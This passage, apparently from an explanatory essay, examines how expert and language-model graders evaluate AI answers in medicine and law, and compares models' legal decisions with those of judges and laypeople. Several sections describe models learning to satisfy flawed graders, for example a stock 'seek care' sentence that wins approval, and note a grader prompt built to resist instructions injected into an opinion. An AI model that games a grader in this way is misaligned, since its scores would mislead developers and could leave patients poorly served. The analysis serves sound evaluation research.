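A preference for longer drafts may be justified. A longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one omits, and Claude may well have improved the weaker drafts when it had more space. Yang and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for useful content. A better test would be to pad a draft with sentences that add nothing and see whether lawyers like it more.

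Switching to rubrics wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, because training on rubrics led the medical model in the first section to write its bloated reply.

### Were the rubrics too weak?

Yang and colleagues also compared the drafts criterion by criterion. The two drafts received the same points in about three quarters of these comparisons. When an "excellent" and an "intermediate" draft received different points, the excellent one scored higher only 57% of the time. Removing the penalties for errors hardly changed the lawyers' results, so the penalties weren't responsible.

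Some rubrics were very short. The one for revising the indemnification clause had six criteria, and the one for finding the right filing form for a contested proxy statement had two. Claude Opus 4.6 can probably name the right form whether it is told to produce excellent or intermediate work. Experts can use a rubric like this to check that an answer is correct, but it gives them little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

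Nagl objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and that the instructions to Claude raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is good at detecting that. In one German mock examination in public law, graded from 0 to 18, graders without a marking scheme spread their grades over 5.25 points, while a group with one spread theirs over 2.94. Agreement doesn't prove that the grades were right, but if a student overlooks an issue, a scheme that lists it makes the omission hard to miss.

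Yang and colleagues tried to answer the objection about the six qualities by producing drafts that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Choosing between two drafts still did better than rubric scoring, by a similar margin, matching the intended order 58% of the time against 45%. But GPT-5.4 judged these drafts, so we don't know whether the result would hold for lawyers.

The intended order is also open to doubt. Drafts were labelled "excellent" because Claude was told to write them that way, but it may not have succeeded. When the researchers checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it preferred the excellent draft to the good one 69 times in 100. They decided against a clearer contrast because they wanted the comparisons to be difficult. Some of the choices counted as errors may therefore have been sound.

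The results for experienced lawyers make this more plausible. Lawyers with at least 20 years' practice matched the intended order in only 56% of their choices, compared with 75% for those with three years or less. The groups had only seven and three lawyers respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. But if choices work by bringing out tacit expertise, the most senior lawyers should gain the most from comparing drafts, and they gained the least, with a lead of 5 percentage points over their rubric scores. The simpler explanation, that comparing is easier than scoring, fits these figures better.

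Evidence from outside JudgmentBench is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite education research in which comparative judgement made essay marking more reliable and less demanding. In Nagl's study of 205 student scripts from four American law school examinations, GPT-5 followed the professors' grades closely when it scored answers with the professor's rubric. Comparing answers in pairs with the same rubric brought no improvement. That test used a machine as the grader, and it may have favoured rubrics because the professor who wrote the rubric also supplied the grades.

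### What a choice leaves out

Suppose two chatbot replies both advise home care for a feverish three-week-old, which is dangerous. A doctor who has to choose between them will pick one, perhaps because it is clearer, and that reply will get a higher score. Both replies would fail a rubric with the criterion "sends the baby to hospital". Bradley-Terry scores, which are calculated from pairwise choices, only place answers relative to one another, so they can't show whether any answer is good enough to use.

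When experts only choose between two answers, every loss counts the same, however good or bad the losing answer was. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, gives evidence of how much this can hide. Experts compared unlabelled work by AI systems and professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Other experts then reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated it catastrophic, the category for things like a wrong diagnosis, in about 3% of their verdicts, and better than the human's in 23%.

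Patwardhan and colleagues had experts justify their choices in writing to recover some of the missing detail. The justifications showed that Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. A new prompt that made GPT-5 check its files, largely for layout, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. So presentation, like length, seems to affect which work experts prefer.

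Each of these richer comparisons took more than an hour on average, because the tasks take a professional about seven hours and often come with several files. The two-minute choices in JudgmentBench are therefore a poor guide to how long comparisons take on larger pieces of work. Even with that much time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The tasks are still used to test newer models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI systems, ran GPT-6 Astra on them in September 2026.

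A rubric records which criterion an answer failed without the expert having to write anything more. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues chose rubrics for this reason in *PRBench* (2025). They argue that popular votes between chatbots are noisy, subjective and hard to learn from. For their benchmark, the data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance with 19,356 yes/no criteria. Each criterion is weighted from −10, for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalid, to +10, for something essential.

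With these records, the researchers could group similar criteria and look for specific weaknesses. GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16 on a group of criteria about international tax law. A developer could also find a weakness in tax law by sorting experts' choices between two answers by topic, but the choices alone wouldn't show which step of the analysis had failed.

Experts still need judgement to apply the criteria. An independent expert endorsed 93.9% of the PRBench criteria as valid, but when two experts checked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met them, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.589). Vague drafting probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Akyürek and colleagues had told the writers to make every criterion objective and limit it to a single point.

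Reasons matter most when somebody has a right to challenge the result. Nagl explains that under German law, examiners must give a candidate the essential reasons for a grade, and "this script was better than that one" doesn't provide them. German law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, which can be hard to follow with a rubric. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for deciding whether a contract exists and 6 for working out the damages. A candidate who argues convincingly that there was no contract never reaches the damages, so she can earn at most 4 out of 10. Scoring her out of 4 instead would give her full marks for a much shorter piece of work. The examiner has to decide how many points the alternative solution deserves, and may not have foreseen it when writing the rubric.

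Some researchers combine the formats. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an automated grader receives the rubric for a GDPval task and chooses between an AI system's work and an expert's. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics, and the researchers used automatic scores to select pairs of answers that clearly differed. A person then checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept only those where the person agreed with the automatic preference. This makes the labels easier to explain and audit, but it also discards the pairs where a lawyer disagreed with the scores, which could have revealed what the rubric had missed.

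## Can a language model grade in the expert's place?

Whatever method experts use to grade answers, they are slower than the systems that produce them. The lawyers in the previous section took nearly five minutes to score one draft against a rubric. At that pace, scoring 500,000 answers from a training run would take about 39,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use a language model to grade, and ask experts only to help design the grader and check a sample of its verdicts.

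Using language models to grade in the expert's place has quickly become common in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used an automated grader. Seven appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026. About two thirds of the studies used OpenAI's models as graders.

### What the grader reads and writes

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built a language-model grader. They had language models write second opinions on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The grader, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored the opinions from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual accuracy, quality of reasoning and safety.

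For each score, the grader receives the patient's case, one opinion and a prompt about a single criterion. The prompt defines the criterion, describes what earns each score from 0 to 3, and explains when the criterion doesn't apply. It also separates the case and the opinion from the instructions, because the grader might otherwise follow a sentence in the opinion as an instruction. The grader returns a reason and a score, or "not evaluable". It receives the published diagnosis only when it scores the final conclusion, so the diagnosis can't affect its scores for the reasoning.

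The rubric, which physicians developed, also limits the problem with adding up points described in the first section. An opinion that invents an important fact, such as a test result, gets 0 for factual accuracy. If the diagnosis or treatment plan relies on that fact, it can't score above 1. This makes it harder for good organisation to compensate for a made-up test result.

Six physicians scored opinions on 110 cases. Bokov and colleagues used 80 of the cases to tune the grader and 30 to check it. For each criterion, a search program tried different wordings of a short extra instruction to find the one with the lowest mean absolute error, the average gap between the grader's score and the physician's. If a physician scores three opinions 3, 1 and 2, and the grader scores them 2, 1 and 3, the gaps are 1, 0 and 1, and the error is 0.67.

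A low error doesn't guarantee a useful grader. If physicians give 80% of opinions a 3 and the rest a 2, a grader that always answers 3 has an error of only 0.2, but it can't tell any two opinions apart. Bokov and colleagues accept that the error isn't a complete measure of validity.

Most developers check their graders less thoroughly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts. In the other 36, the median number of experts was three.

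### Agreeing with doctors as well as doctors do

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a much larger check, against the physicians' met-or-not-met verdicts described earlier. The measure was macro F1, which is built from two simpler ones. Suppose we want to know how well a grader spots bad answers. Its precision is the share of the answers it fails that the doctor also fails. Its recall is the share of the answers the doctor fails that it fails too. F1 combines them:

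F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails. The two doctors in the first section each passed 77 of 100 answers, and they agreed on 65 passes and 11 fails. If we treat Doctor A as the grader and Doctor B as the truth, precision, recall and F1 are all 65/77, or 0.84, for passes and 11/23, or 0.48, for fails. Macro F1 is therefore 0.66. If Doctor A had passed everything, the F1 for passes would have risen to 0.87, but macro F1 would have dropped to 0.44, because Doctor A would have caught none of the answers Doctor B failed.

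On HealthBench, a model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Li and colleagues give a macro F1 of 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. They report a similar result for MedHELM, a collection of medical tests that involved 49 clinicians. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of language models and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

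These results mean that replacing one clinician with the automated grader lowers agreement only slightly. Both MedHELM figures still count as poor on the common scheme in the first section, so they don't show that the clinician or the grader is reliable.

Disagreement between doctors, which Li and colleagues treat as a limit on how well a grader can perform, is a limit only if we compare the grader with one doctor at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) also compared graders with a consensus. Five language models filled in the blanks in 3,800 flashcards that German medical students use for revision. Ten physicians and nine language models then marked the answers correct or incorrect.

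The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. It was higher between one physician and the consensus of the others, at 0.709, because a consensus contains less noise than one colleague's verdicts. The best automated grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694. With a large enough panel, a grader could in principle agree with the consensus more closely than any single physician does.

Flashcards are an easy case because the answers are short and the physicians had the correct answer in front of them. Even so, the physicians agreed only moderately on which answers were right.

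Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and found a median agreement with experts of 83% in 13 studies, a median kappa of 0.78 in 10 studies, and a median correlation of 0.69 in 13 studies. Model graders usually did best on narrow factual questions. One agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, while another reached 73% agreement on mental health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective.

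Those medians cover only a small part of the 134 studies, and researchers may be more likely to report agreement when it is high. The figures also depend on how agreement is measured. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. In another, 80% agreement became a kappa of 0.59 after correction for chance. These results are good for many purposes, but they are weak evidence that a grader can be trusted on a task where nobody has checked it.

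### Noticing what a reply leaves out

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested graders on a harder task, deciding whether a medical answer is complete. A patient can check a false statement against another source, but nothing in a reply shows that it has left out a dangerous drug interaction.

One set of 540 chatbot answers came from MedExpert, a collection covering pregnancy care and the mental health of young adults. Clinicians had marked what each answer omitted and how much harm the omission could do. DeLucia and colleagues called an answer incomplete if it had at least one omission worse than mild, as 34% did.

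The other set was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 checked a ready-made "ideal" answer for each conversation against physicians' criteria. DeLucia and colleagues called an answer incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of the criteria, and 77% of the answers were incomplete. MedExpert is the better test, because on HealthBench the verdict treated as the clinician's came from another automated grader.

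The graders were Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Mini. Each graded answers on a three-point scale, on a five-point scale based on potential harm, and against a checklist specific to the question. On MedExpert, the graders' AUC for telling complete answers from incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench, the highest AUC was 0.66, excluding results from the checklist, which GPT-4.1 had also used to set the "correct" verdicts.

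Suppose a hospital used one of these graders to pick out answers for clinicians to review. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, the clinicians would still have to read 90–92% of all the answers, about as many as if they chose them at random.

When DeLucia and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini worked examples and more detailed instructions for the three-point scale, its F1 for spotting incomplete HealthBench answers rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The model was flagging more answers without getting better at choosing which to flag, and F1 alone would not have shown this failure. Because 77% of the answers were incomplete, a grader that flagged every one would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than any of these graders achieved without the checklist.

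DeLucia and colleagues found that when a grader and the clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their accounts of what was missing matched fully in only 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The grader's response listed missing advice about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

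The grader's suggestions in this example seem reasonable, and two clinicians might also have named different omissions. GPT-5 Mini, one of the graders, also decided whether the reasons matched. So the 24.6% doesn't prove DeLucia and colleagues' suggestion that most of the other verdicts were right by accident. But the difference in reasons matters if software uses the grader's reasons to improve the answer. In this example, the software would add advice about pre-eclampsia and still not mention the falling weights.

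The more worrying errors are those where a grader passed an answer that the clinician considered incomplete. The most common reason was that the grader didn't detect the omission, which accounted for 49–77% of these cases, depending on the type of rubric. Worked examples helped graders detect more omissions, but the graders then more often classed them as unimportant.

The strongest graders of late 2026 might do better, since none of the three was a leading model by then. DeLucia and colleagues' results also don't contradict the good results on HealthBench. Checking whether a reply meets a criterion that a physician has written is much easier than judging whether anything important is missing, because the physician has already decided what matters.

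### Eleven criteria and a Polish examination

A grader's agreement with experts can also vary between criteria within one task. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Williams and colleagues compared five automated graders with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them, and combining the graders into a jury helped only a little. A single average over all eleven criteria would hide the ones on which the grader fails, so Bokov and colleagues recommend checking each criterion separately.

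The evidence from law is thinner. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik each had the same time limit as human candidates to write a judgment on a case the researchers hadn't seen beforehand. The official examiners marked the judgments.

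GPT-4o also marked the models' written judgments, using eight criteria from the examining committee's own documents. Of the 100 points, 30 were for using the right legal provisions, 30 for connecting the facts to the conclusion, 20 for the structure of the judgment, 10 for the wording of the ruling, and 10 for language and style. The examiners didn't pass any of the models on the written part, and GPT-4o's marks often differed from theirs.

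The paper's title is too sweeping for a study in which one grader marked three models' work on one case. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. Nagl's study of American law examinations, described in the previous section, found that GPT-5's grades closely followed professors' grades when it had the professor's rubric.

The rubrics may explain some of the difference. A professor's rubric for one question can list the issues a good answer should raise, but the Polish criteria apply to any case. One of them is whether the candidate used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". To apply it, the grader has to work out which laws govern the dispute. Karp and colleagues found that citing the wrong provisions was one of the main weaknesses in the models' own work, so a grader with the same weakness may miss the mistake.

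Karp and colleagues also argue that the law requires an answer to always be correct, whereas graders are usually good enough only "on average". Human examiners don't meet that standard either, but a candidate who fails can ask one to justify the mark. A grader's average accuracy doesn't show whether that candidate's mark was right.

### Identical statistics, different mistakes

Suppose doctors read 1,000 chatbot replies and fail 100 of them. Twenty are dangerous, such as home-care advice for a feverish newborn, and the other 80 are merely unclear or too long. Two automated graders each catch 80 of the 100 failures and wrongly fail 20 good replies. Both agree with the doctors on 96% of the replies and have a kappa of 0.78, the same as the median in the review of 134 studies.

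Suppose one grader misses 20 replies that are too long, and another misses the 20 dangerous ones. Agreement, kappa and F1 don't distinguish between these graders, because they weight every mistake equally. To find out which kind of grader they have, developers would need to test it on replies with known errors that range from trivial to life-threatening. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found none that had done this.

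Using several graders can reduce errors, but not if they all make the same mistakes. If three graders are each wrong on 10% of replies, a majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but still on 10% when their mistakes are identical. Models trained on similar text may well share gaps in their knowledge, particularly if they come from the same company. In 27 of the 49 studies, the only graders were GPT models.

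The evidence on juries, which are groups of model graders from different companies, is mixed. In the larger review, they were among the graders that agreed best with experts, with agreement rates of up to 96%, but Williams and colleagues' jury brought little improvement. Agreement among the graders doesn't show that they are right, because graders with the same blind spot will make the same mistakes.

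The same problem arises when a model grades its own work, because it may miss an error for the same reason it made the error. Philipp and colleagues tested this by having every grader mark the same answers, so that differences in answer quality couldn't affect the comparison. Four of the five models that had answered the flashcards rated their own answers more favourably than graders from other model families did.

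Automated graders also rarely decline to judge an answer. The physicians in that study could decline if they lacked the expertise, and they did so more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine automated graders declined in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never declined. If a developer relied on such a grader to flag uncertain cases for a human expert, it would flag almost none, even though some of its verdicts are wrong.

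Some graders respond to the wrong features of an answer. Li and colleagues describe graders that rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, or took an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts well in their original form (kappa = 0.78) but poorly after researchers altered them (kappa = 0.24). If a validation set contains mostly ordinary answers, a grader can do well by relying on features that usually go with quality. It will then fail on unusual answers, and training a model against a grader tends to produce them.

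### Training on the grader's verdicts

Most of these studies used the grader only to measure answers, and 3 of the 49 used a grader's scores to train a model. Most of the reassuring evidence therefore comes from measuring answers, which is less demanding than training.

The 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards*, from researchers at Scale AI, is an influential example of training this way. A language model wrote a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. During training, a second model graded each new answer against the rubric. In one version, the second model judged each criterion separately and a program added up the points, while in the other it read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Training with rubrics improved HealthBench results by roughly 30% compared with training on a simple overall rating.

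That is a large gain, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics that a language model applies. A model that has learned to satisfy rubric graders will tend to score well on it whether or not it would serve patients better. For example, the medical model in the first section improved on detailed rubrics while getting much worse on clinicians' own criteria.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used graders to produce the training data for a reward model. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question from a set of ten legal passages. In half the sets, the researchers had removed the passage that contained the answer, so the right response was to say that the passages weren't sufficient.

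GPT-OSS-120B then labelled each response by whether it attempted an answer and, if so, whether the passages supported the answer, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. If the passages didn't contain the answer, a response that declined to answer beat one that attempted an answer. Otherwise the rule compared the labels in order and stopped at the first difference. This produced 1,220 pairs with a clear winner.

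When three other models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed. This is weaker support than it looks because, as Franzone and colleagues acknowledge, no lawyer checked the labels. The fixed rule may also make the graders look more consistent than they are. When the passages lack the answer, the rule uses only whether a response declined, which is easy to see. Graders could disagree about something subtler, such as whether a passage supports a conclusion, without changing many of the preferences.

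Training on these pairs barely helped at first. Ministral-8B, a small model, chose the preferred response in 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% afterwards. The problem was length, since a response that declines to answer is usually much shorter than one that attempts it. Accuracy rose to 84.9% after Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses so that the two in a pair had similar lengths, and added general pairs from outside the law.

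The same grader had labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the 84.9% mainly shows that the reward model had learned the grader's preferences. Two American tests with independent correct answers are more informative. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model had favoured "yes" almost every time, and training largely corrected this. On bar examination questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. An automated grader's verdicts can therefore teach a model something about law, at least when the answer is in the text of a statute. There is less evidence that they help when the model has to weigh competing conclusions.

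Even a grader that passes its checks can become unreliable during training. Suppose a doctor would approve 10 of 100 replies written by an untrained model. The grader approves the same 10, but also 5 bad replies because they contain the line "seek care if symptoms get worse", which it wrongly counts as proper advice about urgency. It agrees with the doctor on 95 of the 100 replies.

Training now makes approved replies more common and rejected ones rarer. If it continues until the model writes only replies that the grader approves, and the ratio of good to bad replies among them stays the same, a third of the model's replies will be bad. Because the grader approves these too, its agreement with the doctor will have fallen from 95% to 67%, although the grader has not changed. The share of bad replies could easily be higher, because a stock sentence is probably easier to learn than good judgement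 about urgency.

The *Rubric Dropout* experiment in the first section fits this pattern, because the training grader missed a decline that a stronger grader detected. A developer who had compared the training grader with doctors only at the start would have seen good agreement and rising scores, with no reason to stop training.

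## Do models weigh circumstances as judges and ordinary people do?

Deciding a legal case involves more than grading an answer, because the model has to choose an outcome and may have to balance the law against what seems fair to the people involved. Researchers have given language models some of the same cases as human judges and laypeople. They can change one circumstance, keep the rest of the case the same, and see whether the decision changes.

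### A sympathetic defendant

In an experiment published in 2016 by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. The case file came in four versions, which varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically. In theory, of these two factors, only the precedent should influence the appeal.

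Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. It responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, whereas the judges had done the opposite. Students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The comparison includes only 31 judges, about eight per version, so two judges changing their minds could move the result for one version by 25 percentage points. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the judges as influenced by the defendant's qualities only "at the margins". Researchers can run GPT-4o on the file as often as they like, but this only measures its response to one appeal more precisely.

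### Which state's law governs a car accident?

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had designed for an earlier experiment with 61 federal judges. Two people who live in the same state have a car accident in another state, and the court has to choose which state's law to apply.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard favours the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties live. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which makes eight versions of the case.

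According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech article on the paper, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, adds that the judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the difference could be due to chance.

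The French account compares the judges' 52% to a coin toss, but a judge with firm views would also score about 50%. Suppose a judge thinks a dispute between two neighbours belongs under the law of their home state, wherever the court sits. The researchers would mark her right in every South Dakota version and wrong in every Wyoming version. A colleague who always prefers the law of the place of the accident would get the opposite marks. Across all eight versions, both would score 50% without guessing.

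Klerman and Spamann acknowledge a related flaw. The South Dakota and Wyoming versions differ both in whether the law is a rule or a standard and in which state's law it selects. If judges comply more often in the Wyoming versions, it may be because they find rules easier to follow, or just because they like the result of this particular rule.

### Error or discretion?

The war-crimes result shows either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom", according to a Washington Post article quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, arguing that a standard gives judges some freedom and that judges who seem inconsistent may be avoiding decisions that would be morally or socially wrong. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" after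 pointing out that they also apply the law rigidly.

The car accident case doesn't support this defence very well. Wyoming's rule gives judges no such freedom, yet some departed from it too. If judges had departed from the law to be fair, they might also have favoured the more sympathetic party, and they didn't to any measurable degree. They could have been fair in some other way, perhaps by preferring whichever state's law gave the better result. But Posner also said in the lecture that the human judges occasionally made factual or legal errors, so at least some of the gap between 52% and 100% is probably due to mistakes.

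Other models' scores are another reason for caution. Computertrends reports that Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50%. GPT-4.1's score was almost the same as the judges', but nobody takes this as evidence that it uses discretion wisely.

Neither experiment can show whether the judges were right to depart from the law, because the researchers recorded only whether each decision followed it. They could ask a separate panel which legally correct outcomes seemed unjust, without showing the panel any decisions. If the judges mostly departed from the law in those cases, that would strongly support the view that they were using discretion. Departures spread evenly across all the cases would look more like error. Even then, people could reasonably disagree about whether a convicted man's character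 should affect his appeal.

Posner and Saran also suggest why language models might be more formalist than judges. Models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, in which judges apply the law and don't admit to making it. If a judge decides partly out of sympathy but writes an opinion that cites only precedent, a model trained on that opinion will learn only about the precedent. Posner calls this the paradox of the official story. If he is right, training a model on more published opinions won't teach it how judges really use their discretion. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them, but that conclusion depends on whether judges' departures from formal law are worth keeping.

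A larger study suggests that models can take justice into account but are bad at balancing it against the law. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short case descriptions and covered about 50,000 decisions. People gave weight to both law and justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

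Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying them with precedents hardly changed their decisions. They became somewhat less rigid when the researchers told them to consider sympathy for a party, or asked them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves. The second result suggests that the models had learned something about how judges depart from the rules, even though they didn't apply it when deciding cases themselves.

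So "follow the law, but be fair" is a vague specification for a developer to give a model. It doesn't set how much weight each aim should get, and the right weights change from case to case, as they did for the two patients with chest discomfort. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may weigh the two aims differently.

### How long is a reasonable traffic stop?

Juries also apply standards, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, and the law often expects their answer to reflect what ordinary people think. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested whether models share ordinary people's intuitions by asking for reasonable values for 25 quantities, such as the minutes a typical traffic stop should take, the weeks a building project can overrun, and the days the government can detain an immigrant before removal.

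The researchers recruited 500 people online and asked about half for the reasonable quantity and the rest for the ideal one. Having both answers let them tell whether models that differed from people leaned towards the ideal or away from it. Earlier work had found that people's idea of a reasonable amount lies between the average and the ideal. For example, if building projects typically overrun by six weeks and people would ideally want no delay, they might call three weeks reasonable. Twenty-six models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI answered only the "reasonable" version, 20 times each.

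The models' answers differed statistically from people's but often stayed within the same range. This is fairly impressive, because the questions have no official answers to look up and the models had to reply with only a number. However, the models' answers varied much less than people's, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

The way the researchers cleaned the data doesn't explain the uniformity. They removed extreme answers with a common test based on the spread of the middle half of the responses. If that half ranged from 10 to 20 minutes, for example, the test would discard anything above 35. People give more extreme answers than models do, so this step should make the two groups look more alike.

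A narrow range of answers avoids some of the unwanted variation in human judgement, but it also loses variation that comes from people's different experiences of, say, police stops. Twelve jurors who think a stop should last anywhere from 5 to 30 minutes have to argue about it, and someone may mention a circumstance the others hadn't considered. If twelve copies of a model all answered 15 minutes, there would be little to argue about, and a court would get the false impression that the community agrees.

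The models' answers also favoured the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research to check them.

Legal knowledge may explain part of the lean towards government. In 2001 the US Supreme Court treated six months as a presumptively reasonable limit on detaining an immigrant awaiting removal. A model that has learned about this decision might answer 180 days, while a person who has never heard of it might say 14. The model's answer would favour the government because it reflects the law. Legal knowledge wouldn't explain a lean on questions where no court has set a number, and it would still make the model a poor guide to what ordinary people think.

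The study can't show how models weigh circumstances, because its questions describe almost none. A person asked about a traffic stop has to imagine the details, and some may picture a broken tail light while others picture a drunk driver. Human answers might vary less if everybody read the same detailed story. A better test would add one fact at a time, such as a child in the back seat, and compare how much people and models change their answers.

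### Real criminal cases

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more to weigh. Its benchmark contains 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, image and text evidence. A model also receives the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and must produce the charge, the type of outcome, the sentence and the reasons.

For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One sets out what the court decided. Another applies the statute rigidly, whatever the circumstances, and a third relies on the story of the case without proper legal support. The researchers then calculated which of the three was closest to the model's own decision:

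distance = λ₁ × (1 if the types of outcome differ, otherwise 0) + λ₂ × |ln(1 + s) − ln(1 + s′)| / ln(1 + longest sentence)

Here s and s′ are the two sentences, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The logarithms make the measure depend more on proportional differences than on absolute ones. When sentences are measured in months, the gap between one year and two counts nearly seven times as much as the gap between ten years and eleven.

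Tu and colleagues tested the models on 128 of the cases. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases.

| Model | Closest to the court's judgment | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 44 | 26 | 58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
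| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 matched the court's judgment most often, in 93.75% of 128 cases. With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be between about 88% and 97%, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The commercial models erred by rigidly applying the statute's default in 7 to 15 cases each, while the open models did so in 15 to 26, so the commercial models were, if anything, less rigid. Rigid outcomes make up most of their errors because they made so few of the other kind, which was relying on unsupported grounds. Tu and colleagues conclude that the main type of error changes with scale, from unsupported grounds in the open models to the statute's default in the commercial ones, but the counts suggest a less dramatic change. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the split of 7 to 5 is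 too close to show that either type predominates.

The "unsupported" label also needs care, because the distance depends only on the outcome and the sentence. A model gets this label if its decision is closest to what the lawyers wrote for that failure, even if its reasoning was different. For example, an open model that misread the evidence and guessed a sentence could get the same label.

GPT-5.6 gave exactly the court's sentence in 109 of the 128 cases (85%), which is its most surprising result. In the 1981 sentencing study described earlier, American judges often disagreed about whether to send someone to prison at all. If judges differ that much, even an excellent judge shouldn't be able to match a particular colleague's sentence that often. Some cases may have been easy because the law fixed the penalty, the precedents pointed to it, or the outcome involved no prison term.

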